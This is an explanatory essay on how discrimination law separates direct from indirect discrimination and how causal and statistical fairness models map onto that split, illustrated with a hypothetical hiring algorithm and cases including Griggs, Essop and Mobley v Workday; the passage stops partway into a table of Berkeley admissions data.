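# Direct and indirect discrimination in law, and causal models of algorithmic fairness

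## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Discrimination law in Europe, and in slightly different terms in the United States, distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a trait such as race or sex, while indirect discrimination means applying a rule that mentions no such trait but still leaves one group worse off. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists and statisticians who study automated decisions have tried to express this distinction mathematically, using models of cause and effect. Lawyers and philosophers dispute how much of the law these models capture.

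### One gap, three possible mechanisms

An employer receives several thousand job applications and uses software to decide whom to interview. The software shortlists 50% of the applicants from one ethnic group, group A, and 30% of those from another, group B. (The figures are imaginary.) Each fact about an applicant has a letter:

| Letter | Role | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| X | protected characteristic, a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment | ethnic group (1 for group A, 0 for group B) |
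| Z | confounder | region where the applicant lives |
| W | mediator | years of experience |
| Y | decision | shortlisting (1 for yes, 0 for no) |
| T | true later outcome | how well the applicant would do the job |

Suppose the software reads the applicant's ethnic group from the form and gives group A a bonus. Applicants from group A then have a 50% chance and applicants from group B a 30% chance, regardless of their experience or where they live.

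Now suppose the software ignores ethnic group and uses only experience, shortlisting 60% of applicants with at least five years and 20% of the rest. Three quarters of group A have at least five years' experience, compared with one quarter of group B, because employers in the trade refused to hire members of group B for a generation. Group A's shortlisting rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, and group B's is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%.

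The software may instead use only region. The employer prefers people who live near its head office in the capital, so the software shortlists 60% of applicants from the capital and 20% of those from elsewhere. Three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B live in the capital, a difference due only to where their grandparents settled. The software therefore shortlists 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the same rates as in the experience example.

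An auditor who has only the two shortlisting rates cannot tell which of these accounts is correct. Records of experience and region would help. In cases like these, where the software does only one of the three things, the records would show which one, since only the bonus would give two applicants with the same experience and region different chances of being shortlisted. But actual software may do all three at once, and the records are often incomplete.

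The difficulty also arises with real institutions. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) discuss graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points above women's. They wrote two sets of equations that each produce this gap. In one, admission depends only on the department a student applies to, and women apply more often to departments that admit fewer people. In the other, admission depends only on sex. A court that knew only the size of the gap could not tell which set described the university.

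### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination is treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The bonus for group A is a clear case of direct discrimination against applicants from group B.

Indirect discrimination is the use of an apparently neutral rule or practice that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, without sufficient justification. Acas, Britain's workplace advice service, points out that it can happen without any intention to discriminate. Both the experience rule and the region rule could be indirect discrimination.

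Whether discrimination is direct or indirect matters because the defences differ. *Equality Act 2010, Section 13* (2010), the British provision on direct discrimination, lets an employer plead that the treatment was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim only where the characteristic is age. For indirect discrimination, *Equality Act 2010, Part 2* (2010) allows that defence for race, which includes ethnic origins, and for the other characteristics that the rule covers. European Union law on race is similar. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) makes objective justification part of the definition of indirect discrimination, and otherwise allows only narrow exceptions, such as a job for which a characteristic related to ethnic origin is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement". The employer with the experience rule can therefore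 argue that the job needs experienced people, and may well win, while the employer with the bonus has almost no defence.

The nearest American counterparts to direct and indirect discrimination are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Neither matches its European counterpart exactly, but disparate impact, like indirect discrimination, can be justified. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) explains that an employer can answer a disparate impact claim under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, by showing that its practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The future of disparate impact is in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in a formal opinion that the doctrine is unconstitutional as currently interpreted. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson have written a rebuttal,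 whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

Deleting ethnic group from the software's inputs does not guarantee that an employer avoids the more serious label. It removes an explicit bonus but leaves the experience rule and the region rule unchanged, and it can even make matters worse. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car insurer that cannot observe how aggressively people drive but can see the colour of their cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges that group. Adding race to a linear model alongside colour removes the overcharge, because the model can then separate the two reasons for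 owning a red car.

Car colour is a proxy here, meaning a feature that can stand in for a protected characteristic. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists home address, neighbourhood and college as likely proxies, so the region rule may also rely on one. Lawyers and modellers disagree about whether a rule that relies on a proxy can count as direct discrimination.

### Causal graphs

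A causal graph is a drawing with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the hiring example, an arrow from X to Y represents the bonus. An arrow from X to W represents past exclusion, and one from W to Y represents the software's use of experience. Region, Z, has an arrow to Y and another to W, since the capital may have more jobs in which to gain experience. A dashed line with an arrowhead at each end connects X and Z. It represents something outside the graph, here family history, that shaped both a person's ethnic group and where that person lives.

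Experience is a mediator in this graph, a variable through which the characteristic affects the decision. Region is a confounder because it is correlated with ethnic group without being an effect of it, and it also affects the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim call this four-part layout the standard fairness model. It is convenient because an analyst has to sort the variables into groups but need not work out how the confounders affect one another, or how the mediators do.

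The problem starts with how the variables are sorted. An arrow in a causal graph allows for a direct influence, which may be zero, whereas a missing arrow rules one out. The strongest assumption in the hiring graph is therefore that X has no direct effect on Z. If landlords in the capital refuse tenants from group B, ethnic group does affect region, and region should be classed as a mediator.

Researchers disagree about whether the place a person lives is a confounder or a mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder. In an example about policing, Kusner and colleagues treat neighbourhood as an effect of race, because housing was historically segregated. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, also treat address as a mediator. They generated 60,800 CVs from American population statistics to audit language models that score job applicants. They classed experience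 and education as job-relevant qualifications, and name and address as demographic proxies, but add that the mediators could be divided differently. The hiring example here assumes that region is a confounder, and a different assumption would change how much of the gap is attributed to confounding.

Under both European definitions, a rule about region is indirect discrimination if it puts group B at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it, whether or not ethnic group caused an applicant to live in a particular region. The law divides discrimination into two kinds, while the causal models split a gap into three parts, so the categories are unlikely to match one to one.

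### Structural causal models and interventions

A graph shows which variables may affect which, but not by how much. A structural causal model adds that. It consists of an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its causes and from background factors that nobody has recorded, together with the probabilities of those background factors. Here is one for the hiring example, with all three mechanisms at work:

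$$W = 4 + 3X + U_W$$

$$Y = 1 \text{ if } W + 2Z + X + U_Y \geq 9, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Z is 1 for applicants from the capital and 0 for everyone else. Applicants from group B have four years of experience on average and applicants from group A have seven. The term $U_W$ covers whatever makes one person's career longer or shorter than the group's average, such as an early start or a spell of illness. The software adds up a score, with a point for each year of experience, two for living in the capital and one for belonging to group A. $U_Y$ is the contribution of everything else in the CV. Nine points earn a place on the shortlist. (To keep the sums short, region has no influence on experience here, which the graph permits.)

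An intervention replaces one of the equations with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Intervening on ethnic group means setting X to 1 for everybody and recalculating the variables that depend on it. Applicants from group B gain three years of experience and the one-point bonus, but where they live stays the same because no arrow runs from X to Z.

Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. An analyst who selects the applicants in group A is selecting people who also tend to live in the capital, so their high shortlisting rate is partly due to their address. An analyst who sets X to 1 in the model gets the effect of ethnic group without the coincidental influence of region. Kusner and colleagues compare an intervention to a randomised experiment, in which an outsider forces a value on a variable. Nobody can run that experiment with ethnic group. An auditor can change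 the ethnicity stated on an applicant's form, but this intervenes only on the software's input and would leave the applicant's years of lost experience unchanged.

### Counterfactuals

Interventions of this kind concern a whole population, whereas a counterfactual concerns a particular case. For example, given what happened to this applicant, what would have happened if she had belonged to the other group? Computing the answer takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

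An applicant from group B lives in the capital and has five years of experience. The software gave her a score of 7.5 and rejected her. The analyst first infers her background factors from these facts. The average experience for group B is four years, so $U_W$ is 1. Her experience and region account for seven points of her score, so $U_Y$ is 0.5. The analyst then sets X to 1 and runs the equations again with the same background factors. Her experience becomes 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 years and her score becomes 8 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 11.5, which puts her on the shortlist.

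The background factors make this a statement about her rather than about an average member of group A. She had a year more than usual for group B, and she keeps that extra year in the imagined world.

The analyst can also set X to 1 for the bonus but hold her experience at the five years she really has. Her score is then 5 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 8.5, and the software still rejects her. The 8.5 is the score to use when asking whether the lack of the bonus led to her rejection, and the 11.5 is the score to use when asking how belonging to group B affected her overall. Counterfactual fairness, a criterion named by Kusner and colleagues, relies on the calculation that gave 11.5. Under this criterion, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with everything that depends on the group allowed to change too. The software is therefore unfair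 to her, and would be even without the bonus, because the extra experience alone would raise her score to 10.5.

The analyst often knows less. If the employer had recorded the rejection but not the score, $U_Y$ could be anything below 2, and the counterfactual would be the probability that she makes the shortlist. She makes it unless the rest of her CV lowers her score by more than two points.

The answer also depends heavily on the causal model. Suppose that group B has less experience only because of region, since there are fewer jobs outside the capital. The model then has no arrow from X to W, her experience stays at five years when X changes, and even the fuller counterfactual gives 8.5 and a rejection. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a tax office that uses software to predict fraud. A local man has an income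 of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's equation gives locals 0.2 more than immigrants, so as an immigrant he would have had 0.7, and the software passes the test only if its prediction is the same at both incomes. A different graph or equation would change the 0.7. With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible graphs.

The result for the rejected applicant cannot be checked by observation, because nobody will see her apply as a member of both groups. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the counterfactual as the result of the three steps, so the steps do not estimate a quantity that has some other definition. Anyone who presents such a result in court has to defend the model that produced it.

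### Four views of the problem

Defenders of the statistical view hold that auditors should judge the software by the observed frequencies of X, Y and, where they have it, T, because such tests need no disputable assumptions about causes. Defenders of the causal view reply that very different mechanisms can produce the same frequencies, so nobody can tell direct from indirect discrimination without a model of the mechanism. Lawyers who take the doctrinal view hold that direct and indirect discrimination are legal categories with their own tests, and that an arrow in a graph does not decide which of them an employer has committed. Social constructionists doubt that X can be a separate cause at all, because they hold that a history of exclusion is part of what it is to belong to group B, not a later effect of belonging to it.

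## What the law asks in a direct and in an indirect discrimination claim

An applicant from group B whom the software rejected can bring a direct claim, an indirect claim or both. In a direct claim, the two sides argue about why the employer rejected her. In an indirect claim, they argue about how the employer's rule affects group B and whether the employer has a good enough reason to use it.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | How the employer can answer |
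|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (Britain, EU) | facts suggesting less favourable treatment because of the characteristic | by proving that the characteristic was not a reason for the treatment |
| Disparate treatment (US) | that the employer acted because of the characteristic, generally with intent | by stating a lawful reason, which the claimant can attack as a pretext |
| Indirect discrimination (Britain, EU) | that a neutral rule puts the group, and the claimant, at a particular disadvantage | by proving that the rule is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim |
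| Disparate impact (US) | that a particular practice causes a disparity | by proving that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity; the claimant can then propose an alternative |

### Direct discrimination and the comparator

Under section 13 of the *Equality Act 2010*, the claimant must show that the employer treated her less favourably than it "treats or would treat others", and that it did so because of a protected characteristic. She needs a comparator, a person without the characteristic whose treatment she can compare with her own. Under section 23, the comparator's circumstances must not differ materially from hers. If she has two years' experience, an applicant from group A with eight years cannot be her comparator. A suitable comparator would be a group A applicant with two years' experience and a similar CV whom the software shortlisted.

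If no actual comparator exists, or the claimant cannot find one, the words "would treat" allow her to use a hypothetical one. A tribunal can infer how the employer would have treated that person from how it treated people in roughly similar positions. Article 2 of the EU's Racial Equality Directive likewise covers how another person "would be treated in a comparable situation".

Rejected applicants rarely know the employer's reasons. Section 136 of the *Equality Act 2010* therefore splits the burden of proof. The claimant must first establish facts from which a court could conclude, if there were no other explanation, that the employer discriminated. The employer then loses unless it proves that it did not discriminate. Article 8 of the directive contains a similar rule.

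British judges have disagreed about the first stage. In 2017 an appeal tribunal held in *Efobi v Royal Mail* that the wording of section 136 had removed the claimant's initial burden. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in another case the same year, and At Work Partnership reports that the Supreme Court has since held that the Act did not change when the burden shifts. Efobi, a Black postman born in Nigeria, had computing qualifications and had applied unsuccessfully for more than thirty technical jobs at Royal Mail. He lost in 2021 because he had no evidence about the race of the people who got the jobs, so the burden never shifted to his employer.

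In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against an individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Where a claimant has no direct evidence of the employer's reason, courts usually follow *McDonnell Douglas v Green* (1973). She must first show that she belongs to a protected class, that she was qualified, and that the employer rejected her in circumstances suggesting discrimination. The employer must then state a legitimate reason, but it does not have to prove that this was the real one. She must then persuade the court that the stated reason is a pretext. An employer whose explanation the court finds unconvincing may still win, although it would lose at this stage in Britain.

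### Intent

In Britain and the EU, an employer's motive does not matter if the protected characteristic was the reason for the treatment. A manager who turns down an applicant from group B to spare her from hostile colleagues has discriminated directly, and so has a manager who turns her down because of a prejudice he is unaware of.

In American law, disparate treatment generally requires an intention to discriminate. The main exception is a rule that classifies people explicitly. In *UAW v Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery manufacturer had barred women who could bear children from jobs that exposed them to lead. The company said the rule was meant to protect unborn children, but the Supreme Court held that the absence of a malevolent motive did not turn an explicit exclusion of women into a neutral rule. For the same reason, the bonus for group A in the hiring example would count as disparate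 treatment whatever the employer's motive.

When a rule is neutral on its face, knowledge of its effects is not enough to show intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a state that preferred military veterans, nearly all of them men, for civil service jobs, the Supreme Court held that a legislature intends to discriminate if it adopts a policy because of its effect on women, but not if it adopts the policy in spite of that effect. An American employer that learns its region rule excludes most of group B and keeps the rule anyway has therefore not committed disparate treatment on that basis alone. Whether a British court would call the region rule direct discrimination depends on how the law treats proxies, which is unsettled.

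### *Griggs* and the origin of disparate impact

Claims about neutral rules go back to *Griggs v Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had confined its Black workers to its lowest-paid department. It required a high school diploma for jobs elsewhere in the plant and added standardised tests on the day Title VII took effect in 1965. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily.

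The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled for the Black workers because neither the diploma requirement nor the tests were "significantly related to successful job performance". It compared such requirements to "built-in headwinds" and said that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as their motivation.

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies turned the ruling into guidance by adopting the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact is considered discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for instance by showing that test scores predict performance at work. As a rule of thumb, the agencies treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse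 impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. In the hiring example, group B's rate is three fifths of group A's.

Claimants must show more than a disparity in the workforce. In *Wards Cove v Atonio* (1989), mostly non-white employees did the cannery work at an Alaskan salmon cannery, while mostly white employees held the better jobs. The Supreme Court held that the claimants had to identify the particular practices that produced the disparity. Otherwise, it reasoned, many employers would find quotas the only practicable way to avoid being sued. The Court also held that claimants bore the burden of persuasion on business justification, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 reversed that part of the decision.

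The 1991 Act wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and a claim now has three steps. The claimant must first prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer proves this, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice that would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity.

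The first step could be difficult for someone suing over software that weighs hundreds of features at once, because she may be unable to say which feature harms her group. Under the 1991 Act, if she can show that the elements of a decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

### Indirect discrimination and *Essop*

British and EU law start from a "provision, criterion or practice", a phrase broad enough to cover a written policy, a test or an informal habit. Defining it properly is the essential first step, according to a guide by the barristers' chambers Serjeants' Inn. The claimant then compares how the provision, criterion or practice affects people with and without the characteristic, within the pool of people to whom the employer applies it. For the region rule, the pool is everyone who applied for the job. Since group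 A is concentrated in the capital, the rule puts group B at a disadvantage. Under section 19 of the *Equality Act*, the rule must also put the claimant herself at that disadvantage, so a member of group B who lives in the capital could not complain about it.

Since January 2024, section 19A of the Act has protected a person who does not share the characteristic but suffers substantively the same disadvantage as those who do. An applicant from group A who lives outside the capital can therefore rely on the harm that the region rule does to group B, unless the employer can justify the rule.

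Until 2017 it was unclear whether claimants also had to explain why a rule disadvantaged their group. In *Essop v Home Office*, civil servants had to pass a Core Skills Assessment to be promoted to certain grades. Consultants found that the pass rate of Black and minority ethnic candidates was about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and that candidates aged 35 or over also did much worse than younger ones. Nobody could explain these differences. The Court of Appeal held that the claimants had to show the reason for their group's lower pass rate, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that they didn't need to.

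Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, explained that a direct claim requires a causal link between the characteristic and the treatment, whereas an indirect claim requires one between the rule and the disadvantage. She saw no requirement to explain why the rule causes the disadvantage, and accepted that claimants commonly use statistics to show that the disadvantage exists. The reasons might be genetic or social, or lie in another of the employer's rules, and the employer might have no control over them.

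An employer can still defeat an individual's claim by proving that the rule did not cause that person's disadvantage. Lady Hale gave the example of a candidate who failed because he did not prepare, or did not turn up at the right time. But a claimant who challenges the region rule does not have to establish whether region is a mediator or a confounder.

### Justification and less discriminatory alternatives

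To justify the rule in Britain and the EU, the employer must prove that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are proportionate. Under the directive, the means must be "appropriate and necessary", which British courts read as reasonably necessary. A tribunal weighs the rule's usefulness to the employer against the harm it does to the group.

The employer might defend the region rule by saying that staff must reach the head office at short notice. That aim is probably legitimate, and living nearby helps to achieve it. But asking applicants whether they are willing to move would achieve it nearly as well and screen out fewer members of group B, so the region rule would be hard to defend as necessary. The employer has a better case for the experience rule, though it may have to explain why it requires five years rather than three.

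American law separates these questions. Business necessity concerns the link between the practice and the job. At a further step, the claimant has the burden of showing a less discriminatory alternative. A British claimant can also suggest an alternative, but the employer has to satisfy the tribunal that its rule is proportionate. The difference matters for software because the employer or its supplier usually holds the data needed to build and test an alternative model.

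### *Mobley v Workday*

In *Mobley v Workday*, the best-known American case about hiring software, Derek Mobley sued the company that supplies employers with software for screening applicants, rather than the employers. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

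The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), let Mobley's disparate impact claims go ahead. Judge Rita Lin accepted the screening tools as the particular practice he was challenging. She found that the failure of all his applications, together with his allegations about biased training data, supported a plausible inference that the tools disproportionately rejected people with his characteristics. Efobi lost in Britain with more than thirty rejections, but that was after a hearing on the evidence. On a motion to dismiss, an American court takes the claimant's allegations as true, and Mobley has not yet proved any of his.

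Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed. He argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but Lin ruled that awareness of adverse consequences does not amount to intent. She accepted that the software could plausibly have detected his race from his degree at a historically Black college and his age from his graduation year, 1995, but he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended the tools to discriminate. She allowed him to renew the claims if evidence of intent emerged.

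Workday also argued that a software supplier is not an employer. Lin held that Workday could be liable as an employer's agent, because its customers had allegedly delegated the traditional task of rejecting candidates to it. A company that sells a spreadsheet is not such an agent, even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty. At the hearing, Lin had asked about a supplier that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without employers' knowledge. Without agency liability, nobody would be liable for that intentional discrimination.

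In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants. According to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's tools in the relevant period.

As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin held on 22 June 2026 that California's employment discrimination statute could apply to applicants living elsewhere, since Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. She also let Jill Hughes pursue an allegation that the software picks up signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screens people out on that basis, but she did not find that the software discriminates. The dispute about Hughes's claim was over whether an earlier order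 had permitted her to add the new allegations. Lin struck out an Asian American claimant's race claim because that claimant had not obtained permission to add it.

Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" and that it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The first statement, if true, would answer a claim about explicit classification, but an impact claim can succeed against software that never sees a protected trait. The second statement is relevant to an impact claim, but the claimants cannot easily check it. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had curated the data and legal privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

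### Job advertisements in the Netherlands and France

Two European equality bodies, unlike the American court, have reached conclusions about an algorithm's effects. Both cases began with experiments by the campaign group Global Witness, which placed job advertisements on Facebook without asking to target men or women. Facebook's delivery algorithm still showed advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women.

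The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided in February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had unlawfully discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, and both bodies treated the matter as indirect discrimination. Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would, but they illustrate why indirect discrimination claims suit opaque systems. The complainants could measure who saw each advertisement, and did not need to reconstruct how the algorithm had chosen those viewers.

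### The federal retreat in the United States

While European bodies were applying indirect discrimination law to algorithms, the American federal government was withdrawing from the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. According to the order, the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, a separate part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal funds.

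The most detailed legal case for the retreat is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion of 9 June that the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had requested. The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, considers the EEOC's version of disparate impact unconstitutional but did not ask for an end to all such claims. It proposed to keep the doctrine as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, and to narrow each step of the claim to fit that purpose:

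- An employer would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements would count as job-related unless the claimant showed otherwise.
- A claimant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not "external factors or other employer practices".
- Any alternative that the claimant proposed would have to be equally effective, taking cost into account.

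The main argument is that fear of liability drives employers to discriminate. In *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city discarded the results, partly because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a claim. The Office of Legal Counsel infers that the doctrine pressures employers to make decisions based on race, and that the government may not bring about indirectly what the Constitution forbids it to do directly. It adds that nearly every qualification has a disparate impact on some group.

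The office can point to a trend in the Supreme Court. When the Court extended disparate impact to housing law in 2015, it warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act to cover discriminatory results, but in *Louisiana v Callais* (2026) the Court read the Act as imposing liability only where circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office wants Title VII to be read the same way.

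*Griggs* is hard to fit into that reading. The Supreme Court found Duke Power liable even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. It struck down a diploma requirement and general aptitude tests, which the office would now presume lawful. The office replies that the finding about intent was doubtful, given the company's segregated jobs and when it introduced the tests. That may be right, but the Court did not base its decision on it. Congress also declared in 1991 that it was codifying business necessity as set out in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. A standard that a merely "convenient" practice can meet looks considerably weaker than the one Congress said it was codifying.

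*Ricci* can also support the other side, because it shows that an employer who reacts to a disparity by discarding results according to race is already liable under Title VII. Employers can respond in other ways, such as finding a test that predicts performance better. The office would restrict some of these responses too, since it considers even a race-neutral change to be intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance.

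The causation requirement could defeat the most claims, depending on what "external factors" means. Black men in North Carolina were less likely to have diplomas because of schooling that Duke Power did not control, and group B in the hiring example has less experience because of what other employers did. If those count as external causes, the claim in *Griggs* would fail. If the office means only that the rule must produce the gap in selection rates, the requirement adds little to *Wards Cove*. In *Essop*, the British Supreme Court accepted that the reasons for a disadvantage may lie outside the employer's control.

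The EEOC has begun to act on the new policy. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending its requirement, in place since 1966, that larger employers report the race and sex of their workforce each year. Lucas argues that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate, while former Democratic commissioners object that the agency will lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). In October the commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). A proposal to withdraw the 1978 Uniform Guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

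The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises employers that the June opinion does not amend Title VII or bind the courts, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and claims under state law can still be brought. Lin's ruling on California law came 13 days after the opinion. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims about age.

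Private claimants would have brought most of the cases anyway. The EEOC receives more than 88,000 complaints a year, and it filed about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, according to the employment law firm Littler (2026). Claimants could lose the agency's help in investigating employers and the ability to cite its guidelines as an authority in court. And if a case reaches the Supreme Court, the justices may agree with the Office of Legal Counsel.

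## The case for statistical fairness tests, and the mechanisms they cannot tell apart

At the first step of an indirect discrimination claim, the claimant usually compares rates, such as the pass rates in *Essop*. Computer scientists have turned such comparisons into formal tests called statistical fairness criteria. An auditor computes them from the observed frequencies of the characteristic, the decision and sometimes the later outcome, without assuming anything about causes.

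### Four criteria

Demographic parity means that both groups have the same chance of a favourable decision:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = P(Y=1 \mid X=0)$$

The difference between the two sides is the total variation. In the hiring example it is 20 percentage points, whichever of the three mechanisms produced it.

Conditional parity means that the rates are equal among people who are alike in some other respect, such as experience:

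$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1, W=w) = P(Y=1 \mid X=0, W=w) \text{ for every } w$$

Software that uses only experience satisfies this, since in both groups it shortlists 60% of the more experienced applicants and 20% of the rest, but software that gives group A a bonus does not. An auditor can also condition on several features at once, including confounders such as region.

Equalised odds uses the later outcome, T. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it because they saw two faults in demographic parity. An employer could achieve demographic parity by choosing carefully among group A and carelessly among group B. And if more people in one group would do the job well, demographic parity rules out even a perfect prediction of who they are. Equalised odds compares people with the same outcome:

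$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1, T=t) = P(Y=1 \mid X=0, T=t) \text{ for } t = 0, 1$$

Equalized odds requires that applicants who would do the job well have the same chance of being shortlisted whichever group they belong to, and that the same holds for applicants who would do it badly. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that covers only those who would do it well.

Calibration starts from the software's score, S, and compares how people with the same score turn out:

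$$P(T=1 \mid S=s, X=1) = P(T=1 \mid S=s, X=0) \text{ for every } s$$

These criteria can conflict. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would do the job well, and that in both groups the software shortlists three quarters of the good applicants and one eighth of the others. Equalised odds holds, but demographic parity fails because the software shortlists 50% of group A and 37.5% of group B. If the auditor treats the decision itself as a two-valued score, calibration fails too, because 90% of the shortlisted applicants from group A would do well, compared with 80% of those from group B.

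### The defence of statistical tests

The main argument for these criteria is that they avoid disputes about causes. Two competent experts who disagree about whether region is a confounder or a mediator must still agree on whether the software shortlisted 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Hardt and colleagues argue that going further requires either a subjective reading of the features or causal assumptions about them.

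Outsiders can also apply the criteria without seeing the software. The formulas behind American credit scores are secret, but Hardt and colleagues had figures on 301,536 scores from 2003, broken down by race and by whether people later defaulted on a debt. They found that with a single cut-off for everyone, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not default. They also calculated that a lender would keep 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

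Statistical criteria also resemble the evidence that courts accept, since claimants like those in *Essop* need not explain a disparity. The American four-fifths guideline is a looser form of demographic parity, written as a ratio:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=0) \geq 0.8 \times P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$$

Ratios and differences can rank the same disparities in opposite orders. Selection rates of 3% and 2% breach the four-fifths guideline with a gap of one percentage point, while rates of 90% and 75% satisfy it with a gap of 15 points.

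*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 American legal actions over algorithms and concludes that machine learning researchers rely too heavily on the four-fifths guideline. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for chance. If an employer shortlists five of ten applicants from group A and three of ten from group B, the rates are the same as in the hiring example, but chance could easily explain the difference between them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends replacing such thresholds with hypothesis tests that take group size into account.

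Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, whom Chien and colleagues cite among the critics of the mismatch between fairness metrics and the law, proposed a measure for European courts called conditional demographic disparity. The auditor compares group B's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones, first overall and then among similar applicants. If the two groups in the hiring example are the same size, group B makes up 58% of the rejected applicants but only 37.5% of the shortlisted ones. If the software uses only experience, this disparity disappears among applicants with similar experience. Group B then makes up a quarter of both the rejected and the shortlisted applicants with at least five years' experience, and three quarters of both among the rest. A court could use these figures to see how much of the disparity is associated with experience, but not to decide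 whether the employer was entitled to use experience at all.

### Berkeley admissions

The best-known case for looking beyond the overall rates is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants, as Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues recount in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025). The 14-point gap that Plečko and Bareinboim discuss matches the figures for the six largest departments, which appear in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*:

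| Department | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted |
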